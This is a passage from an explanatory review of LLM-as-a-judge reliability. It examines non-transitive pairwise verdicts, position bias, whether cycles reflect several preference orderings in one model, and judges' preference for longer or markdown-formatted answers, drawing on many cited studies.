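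To separate the effect of order from other causes, Xu and colleagues called an instruction consistent if the judge favoured the same answer in both orders in all three comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on more than 96% of instructions, which leaves too few to analyse. For GPT-4-Turbo and the three closely matched chatbots, the counts were:

| Instructions | Number | Non-transitive, with ties | Non-transitive, no tie band |
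|---|---|---|---|
| No order flip | 217 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one order flip | 588 | 67 | 22 |

Position-sensitive instructions account for almost all of the non-transitive cases. Across all trios, the share of non-transitive cases also rose as the difference between the judgments in the two orders grew.

In one of the 217 cases, the verdicts formed a cycle and none of them flipped when the answers were swapped. Fixed scores and an added position bias cannot produce such a cycle at temperature 0, so Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause. They suggest that when answers are close, the judge's own criteria can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. But one case is weak evidence, especially as OpenAI's models can return slightly different probabilities for the same prompt, which is why the researchers asked twice.

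An additive position bias can't explain the 22 cycles on position-sensitive instructions either, because averaging the two orders always leaves the preferred answer ahead. These cycles must come from noise, from preferences that no set of scores can represent, or from a position effect that doesn't simply add to the judge's preference.

Xu and colleagues also compared judging both orders with assigning one order at random. For GPT-4-Turbo, judging both orders cut non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction for the three closely matched chatbots. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it increased them slightly. Xu and colleagues conclude that judging both orders can increase non-transitivity when the judge is weak, but the tie band again accounts for much of this result. In a single random order, GPT-3.5-Turbo's probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1, so ties were rare and most of its non-transitive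 cases must have been true cycles. After the two orders were averaged, true cycles made up at most 2% of cases. Judging both orders seems to have replaced most of the weaker judge's cycles with ties, some of which violated transitivity in the milder way.

### Step-by-step reasoning

If position bias caused most cycles, a prompt that reduced the bias should also reduce the cycles. Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo on the same three closely matched chatbots:

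| Prompt | Instructions with no order flip | Non-transitive, with ties | Non-transitive, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Direct choice with a checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Explanation first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Explanation first with a checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |

The checklist was a set of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4-Turbo wrote for each instruction. It made little difference when the judge chose directly. Asking the judge for an explanation first made its verdicts more consistent between orders but more than doubled the number of non-transitive cases.

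*Aligning with Logic* reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Liu and colleagues tested ten judges on three tasks, and step-by-step reasoning lowered the share of cycle-free sets in 29 of the 30 combinations and left it unchanged in the other. On news summaries, the share fell from 88.3% to 42.6% for Llama 2 7B and from 93.1% to 79.4% for DeepSeek-V2. They suggest that a judge that reasons separately about each pair may apply a different standard each time. For example, it might reward accuracy in one comparison and style in the next.

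Noise is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues also found that judges which agreed with themselves more often on repeated prompts had fewer cycles. When a judge writes an explanation, small random differences can more easily lead to a different verdict. The explanation may also push the probability of the final choice close to 0 or 1. If such a verdict flips when the answers are swapped, the average over both orders is very near one half, and tiny differences decide which answer counts as the winner. Neither study separated these possibilities by repeating each trio many times and checking whether the same cycles came back.

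### Why one study reports 68% and another 1%

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a non-transitivity rate of 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, a much newer judge than GPT-4-Turbo. Qwen2.5-Max compared seven chatbots' answers to AlpacaEval questions in both orders, giving an explanation before each verdict. The rate does not measure a collapse of transitivity.

Yu and colleagues draw each question as a graph with seven points, one per answer. If one answer wins in both orders, an arrow runs from the loser to the winner. If the verdict changes with the order, arrows run both ways. They look for groups of three or more answers in which every answer can be reached from every other by following the arrows. They leave out groups in which every pair is a tie. The rate is the share of all answers that belong to such a group.

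A judge with perfectly transitive preferences can score 100% on this measure. Suppose the seven answers have evenly spaced scores, and the judge's position bias is large enough to flip verdicts between neighbours but not between other pairs. Only 6 of the 21 pairs flip, and the better answer wins each of the others. But the two-way arrows between neighbours form a path from the top of the ranking to the bottom and back, so all seven answers belong to one group. If we count flips as ties, 5 of the 35 trios (14%) break the full rule of transitivity, but none of them is a cycle.

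A single odd verdict can have the same effect. If a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that the last beats the first in both orders, all seven again form one group, but this time 5 of the 35 trios are true cycles. The rate in *ELSPR* thus measures how far inconsistencies spread through a set of answers, without distinguishing cycles from flips. When Yu and colleagues allowed ties, Qwen2.5-Max's rate rose on all five of their question sets, as expected if more pairs gained two-way arrows.

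*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, April 2026) counted only true cycles. Four judges compared eight systems' summaries of each of 30 news articles on four criteria, and had to choose "A" or "B". Each article's eight summaries form 56 trios. Depending on the judge and the criterion, 0.8% to 4.1% of trios were cyclic, but 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle.

Each article has 56 trios, so even a low rate of cycles will affect many articles. Llama 3.1 70B had a cycle in 0.8% of trios when judging coherence. If those cycles had been independent, about 36% of articles would have had at least one, and 33% did. Mistral Small 3.1's cycles were more concentrated. At its rate of 4.1%, independent cycles would have affected about 90% of articles, but only half had one. On its worst article, 17 of the 56 trios were cyclic, more than the 14 expected from random choices. Some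 clustering is inevitable because one stray verdict can create several cycles, but this judge clearly failed on a few articles and did well on many others.

Gupta and Kumar write that the typical article had no violations of transitivity. On coherence, that is true for two of the four judges, but for the other two the median article had one cyclic trio. They don't report judging each pair in both orders, so position bias may have created or hidden some of the cycles.

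| Study | What it counts | Treatment of flips and ties | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, *Aligning with Logic* | Sets of five summaries with a cycle | One order, no ties | 4% to 18% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Trios that fit no ranking | Averages near one half are ties | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Trios that form a cycle | No tie band | 0.25% to 2.9% |
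| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Max | Answers in an inconsistent group | Flips are ties | 68% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Trios that form a cycle | Forced choice, no swapping reported | 0.8% to 4.1% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Articles with at least one cycle | Forced choice, no swapping reported | 33% to 67% |

The judges and texts also differ, so the definitions don't explain everything. But the two studies that counted cyclic trios found rates below 5%.

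Gupta and Kumar proposed a second warning sign of unreliable judgments, which uses single scores. They had each judge score summaries from 1 to 5 and used human ratings to find a margin of error that covers the human score at least 90% of the time. The scores within that margin of the judge's score form a prediction set, and a wide set is meant to indicate that a summary is hard to judge. The sets contained about three scores on average for relevance and nearly all five for fluency. Set width correlated with the judge's error at 0.58 across all the data but at no more than 0.34 within any one criterion, so much of the correlation reflects differences between criteria. Once the margin is fixed, the judge's score alone determines the width. With a margin of 2, for example, a score of 3 gives a set of all five values, while a score of 5 gives a set of three. Two judges may therefore have wide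 sets for the same articles only because they gave similar scores.

### What remains in newer judges

The main experiment in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* covers more recent judges. For each of 650 questions, each judge compared every pair of six answers in both orders and could declare a tie. In the easy set, the six answers came from chatbots of very different ability, and in the hard set they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers counted the pairs whose two verdicts were inconsistent and, for each question, the fewest of its 30 verdicts that would have to change to give a ranking.

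Every inconsistent pair needs at least one change, because no ranking fits both of its verdicts. Subtracting these changes leaves the contradictions that would remain even if each such pair were settled in the most convenient way:

| Judge and set | Inconsistent pairs per question | Changes needed | Changes left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5-Chat, easy | 2.15 | 2.16 | 0.01 |
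| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 3.75 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Chat, hard | 6.54 | 6.70 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hard | 6.90 | 7.76 | 0.86 |

On the easy set, the two strongest-known judges had almost no contradictions left after both orders were judged. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's remaining contradictions can affect at most a third of the questions. This count is lenient because pairs whose verdicts flip with order can be settled in whichever direction avoids a cycle, so some cycles may disappear when a judge has many flips. Even so, the large inconsistency scores in this study come overwhelmingly from order flips.

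Twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 questions, with different people seeing the two orders of each pair. On the hard set, their verdicts needed 6.52 changes. About 1.5 of these were left over, more than for any of the 13 general-purpose models. These figures combine several people's preferences, so they don't show that any one person was inconsistent.

The researchers suspected that judges change their criteria from pair to pair. When they had the judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair, inconsistent pairs fell by 16.1% and the changes needed fell by 11.0%. Inconsistent pairs account for at least 89% of the changes needed for every judge on the hard set, so their decline alone should have cut the total by about 14%. The remaining contradictions therefore probably increased. Like step-by-step reasoning, this prompt made verdicts more consistent between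 orders but not more transitive.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Xu and colleagues also looked for cycles between whole chatbots, using win rates over all 805 instructions. They found none among the 20 chatbots when they averaged both orders. When they instead drew one of the four stored results at random for each comparison, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

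The win rates still departed slightly from the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Such differences can reorder a leaderboard. Xu and colleagues ranked the chatbots 20 times, using each in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% kept their position between any two rankings.

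They attribute this instability to non-transitive judging, but a perfectly transitive judge can produce it as well. Suppose the judge gives the answers of two chatbots and two possible baselines these scores, and the higher score always wins:

| Question | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Baseline X | Baseline Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Against X, chatbot A wins all three questions and B wins two, so A ranks higher. Against Y, A wins none and B still wins two, so B ranks higher. No question contains a cycle. The ranking changes because a steady chatbot like A does better against a weak baseline like X, and an uneven one like B does better against a strong baseline like Y. The 20% figure is a good reason to distrust leaderboards that use a single baseline, but it doesn't measure how often the judge contradicts itself.

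### Round-robin ranking and filtered training data

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every chatbot meets every other and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into scores, so no single opponent can decide the ranking. They compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. With a correction for answer length, the rank correlation rose from 95.0% under the single baseline to 96.4% under the tournament. A second measure, Kendall's correlation, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, which means that four more of the 190 pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking. The length correction made a larger difference than the tournament did.

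A full tournament requires many comparisons, so they also designed a version that needs fewer. A new chatbot first faces a random opponent. After each score update, it faces the remaining opponent whose score is closest to its own. On a leaderboard of 20, a new chatbot needs about five opponents, and the resulting rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from the full tournament.

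Round-robin ranking doesn't change any verdict. A cycle among three answers to one question stays in the data, and the Bradley–Terry model still fits a single score to each system. The ranking also depends on the opponents. In the example above, B ranks ahead of A when both baselines take part, but A would lead if a second copy of X replaced Y. Gupta and Kumar tried a more direct repair, which finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. Compared with counting wins, it moved one pair of systems closer to the human order for one judge, moved one pair further from it for another, and changed nothing for the other two judges.

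Training can reduce the inconsistencies. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on human comparisons of summaries, with 10% of the labels deliberately reversed. The model's verdicts were free of cycles in 91.9% of sets. When they replaced the comparisons with a consistent ranking before training, that share rose to 95.4%, but agreement with people stayed at about 70%. Yu and colleagues removed the verdicts by Qwen2.5-Max that conflicted with a ranking by number of wins, about a fifth of the total, and trained a smaller judge on the rest. The smaller judge's rate on their measure of inconsistency fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, while its agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

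In the 2026 version of *ELSPR*, Yu and colleagues added a check on the discarded comparisons. Human annotators agreed with one another on 34.4% of these and on 52.6% of those that were kept, so the verdicts that broke the ranking tended to be on pairs that people also disagreed about.

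## Whether cycles show several preference orderings in one model

Few cycles remain once a judge compares each pair in both orders, and a simple position bias can't explain the rest. The plural-preference reading is that the model follows different consistent orderings on different calls, and a cycle appears only when someone combines the verdicts.

### Three consistent orderings that make a cycle

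The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785 for groups of voters. It works the same way for a single judge that follows each of three orderings a third of the time:

| Ordering, best first | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

No row above the last contains a cycle, but across those rows A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two-thirds of comparisons. If the judge gives one verdict per pair and picks an ordering independently for each verdict, this cycle appears in 30% of trios and the opposite cycle in 4%. Random verdicts would produce each cycle in 12.5% of trios.

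Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a cycle in one person's choices. A student offers an adviser pairs of meeting places. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Ranking the places by distance is consistent within each day, and the cycle comes from combining the days.

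Language models could plausibly show something similar. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators. A model could therefore judge by one set of values in one reply and by another in the next. If so, combining its verdicts into a single ranking would average over views that different users might each endorse, and a user who receives only one reply would see only one of those views.

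### What a mixture of orderings cannot produce

Any ordering that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time, so A must beat C at least 80% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a second adviser who has the same two 90% rates but picks A over C only 70% of the time. No teaching schedule could explain those choices. The general rule is called the triangle inequality:

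P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

A mixture of preference orderings also limits how strong a cycle can be. Each ordering can agree with at most two of the verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so their three rates can't add up to more than 2. If the rates are equal, none can exceed two-thirds. No mixture of orderings can therefore explain a judge that gives each of the three verdicts 80% of the time.

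### A single judge with several criteria

Cycles can also come from one fixed way of judging, as with the judge that ignored small differences in accuracy, clarity and completeness. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer picks the applicant with the higher IQ if the difference is more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. With invented numbers, the applicants might be:

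| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z on experience, but Z over X on intelligence. The rule never changes, so an employer who applied it without error would give the same three verdicts every time. The rates of those verdicts would add up to 3, well above the limit for a mixture of orderings.

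Tversky looked for this pattern in students' choices between five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. From 18 students, he selected eight whose early choices suggested the pattern, and each then compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A also beats C at least half the time. The violations were statistically significant for five students.

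The student with the clearest violations said afterwards that they had chosen the higher payoff when two gambles were similar and the better chance of winning when they were very different. The student doubted that this could lead to intransitive choices.

Regenwetter and colleagues object that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong test, because the adviser with three classrooms would fail it too. They reanalysed data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies, and found about as many violations of the triangle inequality as chance would produce. Even the student who described a two-criterion rule barely violates the inequality. In the worst trio, the left-hand side is 0.70 + 0.85 − 0.40 = 1.15, above the limit of 1, but each rate is based on only 20 choices, so the standard error of the total is about 0.17.

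It can be hard to tell a mixture of preference orderings from a rule that uses several criteria, and psychologists still disagree about the human data. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor describe fitting six replications of Tversky's task with a model that compares gambles one attribute at a time and can produce either transitive or cyclic choices.

### Testing language models for a single ordering

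Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models to see whether cycles show several preference orderings in one model. They gave each model four tasks with 50 items each, or 1,225 pairs per task. The models picked the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. They saw every pair in both orders and under four prompt wordings, several times each. The items were labelled with random letters, and the model had to choose one.

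Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. With rates of 70% and 60%, for example, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition, because the gap in scores between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C.

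A mixture of preference orderings can violate strong stochastic transitivity without producing a cycle. Suppose a judge follows the ordering A, B, C 60% of the time and C, A, B the other 40%. A always beats B, and B beats C 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would therefore require A to beat C every time, but A beats C only 60% of the time.

For each trio, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the A–C rate fell short of the required rate, then averaged the shortfalls. To estimate how much shortfall random variation alone would create, they fitted a curve that predicts each win rate from the difference between the two items' overall win rates, requiring only that the curve never decrease. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from it.

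The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. In one trio, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Combining results from different prompts or orders could create such patterns, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. The excess shortfall remained in all eight combinations for every one of the 27 model and task pairings in their results table. Its median ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

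### What the test rules out

The result from Chawla and colleagues does not rule out every random utility model, although they conclude that it does, because these models imply strong stochastic transitivity only if the noise is equally large for every item. The random utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each option its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. A then beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, although they come from one fixed set of average utilities.

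Testing within a fixed order doesn't remove position bias, either, but only keeps it from changing direction. Suppose A, B and C have log-odds scores of 0, 1.5 and 3, the judge adds 3 to the score of the item shown first, and the prompts always show the earlier letter first. A beats B 82% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time, but A and C each win half the time against each other. Averaging the two orders would remove this violation if the bias is the same for every pair. The pooled data combine both orders, but also four prompts. A test that kept one prompt and averaged its two orders would control for both prompt and order.

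The letters used to label the items may also contribute to cycles. In the published procedure, a program draws two letters for each pair and keeps them attached to the same items for every prompt and in both orders. If a model tends to choose one letter over another, swapping the order of the items doesn't cancel the effect. Different pairs get different letters, so the effect could make three comparisons inconsistent even if the model had only one ordering. Chawla and colleagues concentrated on prompts and order, but they mention that researchers could repeat the test with fixed letters.

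### Fitting several orderings

A failed test of one ordering doesn't show that there are several, so Chawla and colleagues also fitted a mixture directly. Their model contains up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores. On each call, the judge uses set k with probability π(k). It then either tosses a coin, with probability α(k), or chooses according to the scores in that set:

P(i beats j) = Σ π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−(θ(i,k) − θ(j,k))))]

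The sum runs over the sets, and θ(i,k) is the score of item i in set k. If one set has an α of 0.2 and gives i a lead of 1, i wins 68% of the time under that set, compared with 73% without the coin toss. Chawla and colleagues added the coin toss because models often respond to difficult cases with a refusal to choose or a statement that the choice is random. In the pooled data, always picking the first item would look the same as choosing at random.

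They summarise each fit as an effective number of orderings, which gives less weight to rarer orderings. Three equally common orderings give 3, while the shares they found in human votes on the moral dilemmas (59%, 26% and 15%) give about 2.6.

| Judge | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
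| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Human votes | 2.57 | – | – | – |

An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly. The highest numbers may also be less reliable, because the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five when Chawla and colleagues tested it on artificial data.

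The human votes are the clearest example of a division that a single average ranking would hide. In the largest component of the mixture, voters tend to spare children and pregnant women and to sacrifice executives and criminals. In the second largest, voters spare doctors, executives and other law-abiding people of high status at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B has one ordering, which resembles that of the largest human component (rank correlation 0.68). The older Gemma 3 12B has two orderings, and neither resembles either of these human components.

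Some of the other orderings are hard to interpret as values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its components and 41st in the largest one. Chawla and colleagues call such results on factual questions structured confusion.

### How far the fits support the plural-preference reading

The best evidence for several orderings is that they predict new choices. Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture to the rest, and predicted the missing win rates. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering, even when the single ordering also allowed coin tosses. A preference for certain letters could not easily explain this improvement, since the letters on the missing pairs were drawn separately.

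The improvement was largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. It was small or absent on jokes and city populations, which Chawla and colleagues attribute to each model having nearly a single ordering on those tasks. But they also estimate more than one effective ordering on jokes for five of the seven models. The prediction results therefore give little support to the finding that Gemma 4 31B has about three orderings of jokes.

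The violations of strong transitivity don't follow the number of orderings, either. For Gemma 4 31B, the results were:

| Task | Effective number of orderings | Median excess shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| Half-lives | 1.00 | 3.1 |
| Jokes | 3.12 | 1.1 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 1.1 |

The excess of violations is largest on two tasks where the fit finds only one ordering. If several orderings caused the violations, the excess should be largest on jokes. Something else must cause at least part of the excess, such as position bias, letter preferences or uneven noise.

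The fits also pool the four prompts. For jokes, two of the four tell the model to act as a professional comedian. If that role changes which jokes the model prefers, the pooled choices would be a mixture of orderings even if each prompt produced only one. The model would still have several orderings in a sense, but the researchers would have introduced them by varying the prompt.

The comparison also left out the main alternative explanation, because Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with single Bradley–Terry orderings. A model of a judge with one rule and several criteria might predict the missing choices equally well. They name judgments along several dimensions and correlated noise as other possible sources of intransitivity, and acknowledge that their model can't separate correlated noise from multiple orderings.

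A mixture of orderings may fit a model's verdicts well at one temperature but not at another. Suppose a model answers directly with a letter, and at temperature 1 it gives each verdict in Condorcet's cycle with probability two-thirds. At temperature 0.5, each probability rises to 80%, which no mixture of orderings can produce, although only the sampling has changed. Chawla and colleagues used each model's default temperature.

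They don't claim to have found these orderings inside the models. They use "preferences" to mean that a model's choices look as if they came from preference orderings, and they say that confirming the components would require studying the models' written reasoning or internal activity. They also tested no leading closed models, and the largest model they tested had 35 billion parameters. The results for Gemma 4 31B suggest that a newer model can have a single ordering on a task where its predecessor had two.

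### A direct test on moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues applied the limits on mixtures directly in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026). They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. The models read pairs of short scenes, each violating one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty, and chose the scene that was morally worse. The scenes were grouped into six blocks, from most to least severe, with one scene per principle in each block. The models saw every pair in both orders.

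Wasson and colleagues read the models' probabilities for the replies "1" and "2" and analysed each presentation order separately, which gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons. They tested whether each set fitted a single ordering, with every majority choice in agreement, and whether it fitted a mixture of orderings. A set can pass one test and fail the other. Condorcet's cycle fits a mixture but no single ordering. If A always beats B and B always beats C, but A beats C only half the time, the choices fit a single ordering but no mixture.

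A single ordering fitted 36 of the 60 sets, and a mixture of orderings fitted 13. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ordering fitting 10 of its 12 sets and a mixture fitting five. A mixture fitted none of the sets for Gemini or Llama. Wasson and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that these models choose by sampling from several orderings.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the plural-preference reading, but position bias weakens it. The earlier example with scores of 0, 1.5 and 3 also breaks the triangle inequality, since 0.82 + 0.82 − 0.50 is 1.14, which is above the limit of 1. A strong position bias can therefore make a set fail the test for a mixture of preference orderings, whatever the model's underlying preferences are.

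In this study, reversing the order changed the ranking, or which trios violated transitivity, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In one block, Grok treated physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, giving the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six blocks, the choices of four of the five models fit both a single preference ordering and a mixture of orderings. All four models ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from that model's separate sets. The scenes may also explain part of the agreement between models, because people rated the physical harm as more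 severe than the disloyalty in every block.

Averaging makes the mixture test easier to pass. If several sets of rates each fit a mixture of orderings, their average must fit one too, and the average may fit even when the separate sets don't. Rates close to one half always fit, because a judge could produce them by following every possible ordering about equally often. A judge that always picks by position has averaged rates of one half, so the test would wrongly count it as a judge with many orderings.

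The same problem affects *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers. They gave Tversky's gambles and similar ones to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and combined the choices from both presentation orders. For nine of the ten models, a mixture of preference orderings usually described the choices best. The models had to answer with a single token, and if they often chose by position, that would have favoured the mixture.

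### Whether estimates of value fit one scale

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues had six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, read a description of a person's tastes and estimate what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Contradictions in these estimates show how reliably a model estimates someone else's preferences, not what the model itself prefers.

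Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others showed two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive. The two kinds of answers should agree. If a person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $450 for another, and the tickets cost $300 and $320, the first flight is worth $100 more than its price to that person and the second $130 more. The second price would therefore have to rise by $30 to make the offers equally attractive.

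Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and looked for the dollar values that best fitted the average answers. For each model, they divided the questions into nine groups by type of item and described person. For five models, even the best-fitting values differed from the answers by more than chance could explain in all nine groups. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the same was true in four groups. The typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels, although the hotel questions had a different design.

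The mismatch between the two kinds of question was statistically clear in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but models clearly favoured different offers under the two kinds in only 2% to 12.5%. A model can therefore fail this test and still rank most offers consistently.

A fixed mixture of preferences would not explain these failures. Suppose a model used one set of dollar values on half of its calls and another set on the rest. Its average answers would fit the average of the two sets, both when it priced a single item and when it compared two offers, so the model would pass. Several sets of values could explain the results only if the model used them in different proportions for the two kinds of question.

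## Favouring longer answers and the judge's own style

Unlike position bias, a bias toward long answers or the judge's own style remains when the answers are swapped, so swap-and-average counts it as part of the judge's preference. Neither bias causes cycles by itself, because each can be modelled as a bonus added to an answer's score. A judge with these biases can pass every consistency test and appear to have stable preferences.

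Researchers still call both effects biases, usually meaning that the verdicts depart from human votes or favour an objectively wrong answer. That criticism is fair when the judge is supposed to stand in for people. But a verdict that departs from human taste may still reflect the model's own taste, just as a reader can like longer novels than most people do without being mistaken.

### Padded lists

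Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They put the rephrased list before the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer to the original in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%). GPT-4 did so in 2 of 23 (8.7%).

GPT-4 had written the padding, so a bias towards its own wording would probably have pushed it towards the padded answers. But the test covers only one crude kind of padding. A judge that detects a repetitive list may still favour longer answers when the extra text is less obviously redundant, as GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour on AlpacaEval suggests.

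### Correcting a leaderboard for length

The AlpacaEval leaderboard uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers, while its detailed answers won 64.3%. Claude 2.1 and an older GPT-4 each won about 16% under the standard prompt, but Claude 2.1 won 24.4% when asked for detail.

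To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. For each chatbot, the log-odds of beating the baseline on a given instruction are

θ + φ × tanh(ΔL / σ) + ψ × γ

Here θ is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline, and ΔL is how much longer its answer is. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of these length differences, puts them on a common scale. The function tanh levels off at 1, so each further increase in length matters less. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, γ, and for how strongly the chatbot's results depend on it, ψ. If φ is 1 and the other terms are zero, an answer longer by one standard deviation wins 68% of the time, and one longer by two wins 72%.

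After the fit, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rates to estimate how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate then varied only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots, though a gain of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

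The correction can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's poor answers to a few characters and left the good ones alone. The regression then attributed the losses to length and gave an estimated win rate of 25.9%, compared with 3.7% without the correction. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the estimate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that the corrected win rate of a model based on Llama 3 8B still ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the target length in its instructions.

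AlpacaEval's developers originally didn't correct for the judge's preference for longer answers because the data they had analysed showed a similar bias in people. This preference became a problem when chatbots on the leaderboard exploited it in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

The regression can't show why the judge favours length. If longer answers to an instruction contain more useful material, φ also reflects the value of that material. Xu, Zeng and colleagues proved this limit for verdicts in general.

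### Length and formatting in newer judges

Newer judges differ in whether they favour length. Soumik (2026), whose study has the same title as Shi and colleagues' *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other.

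| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
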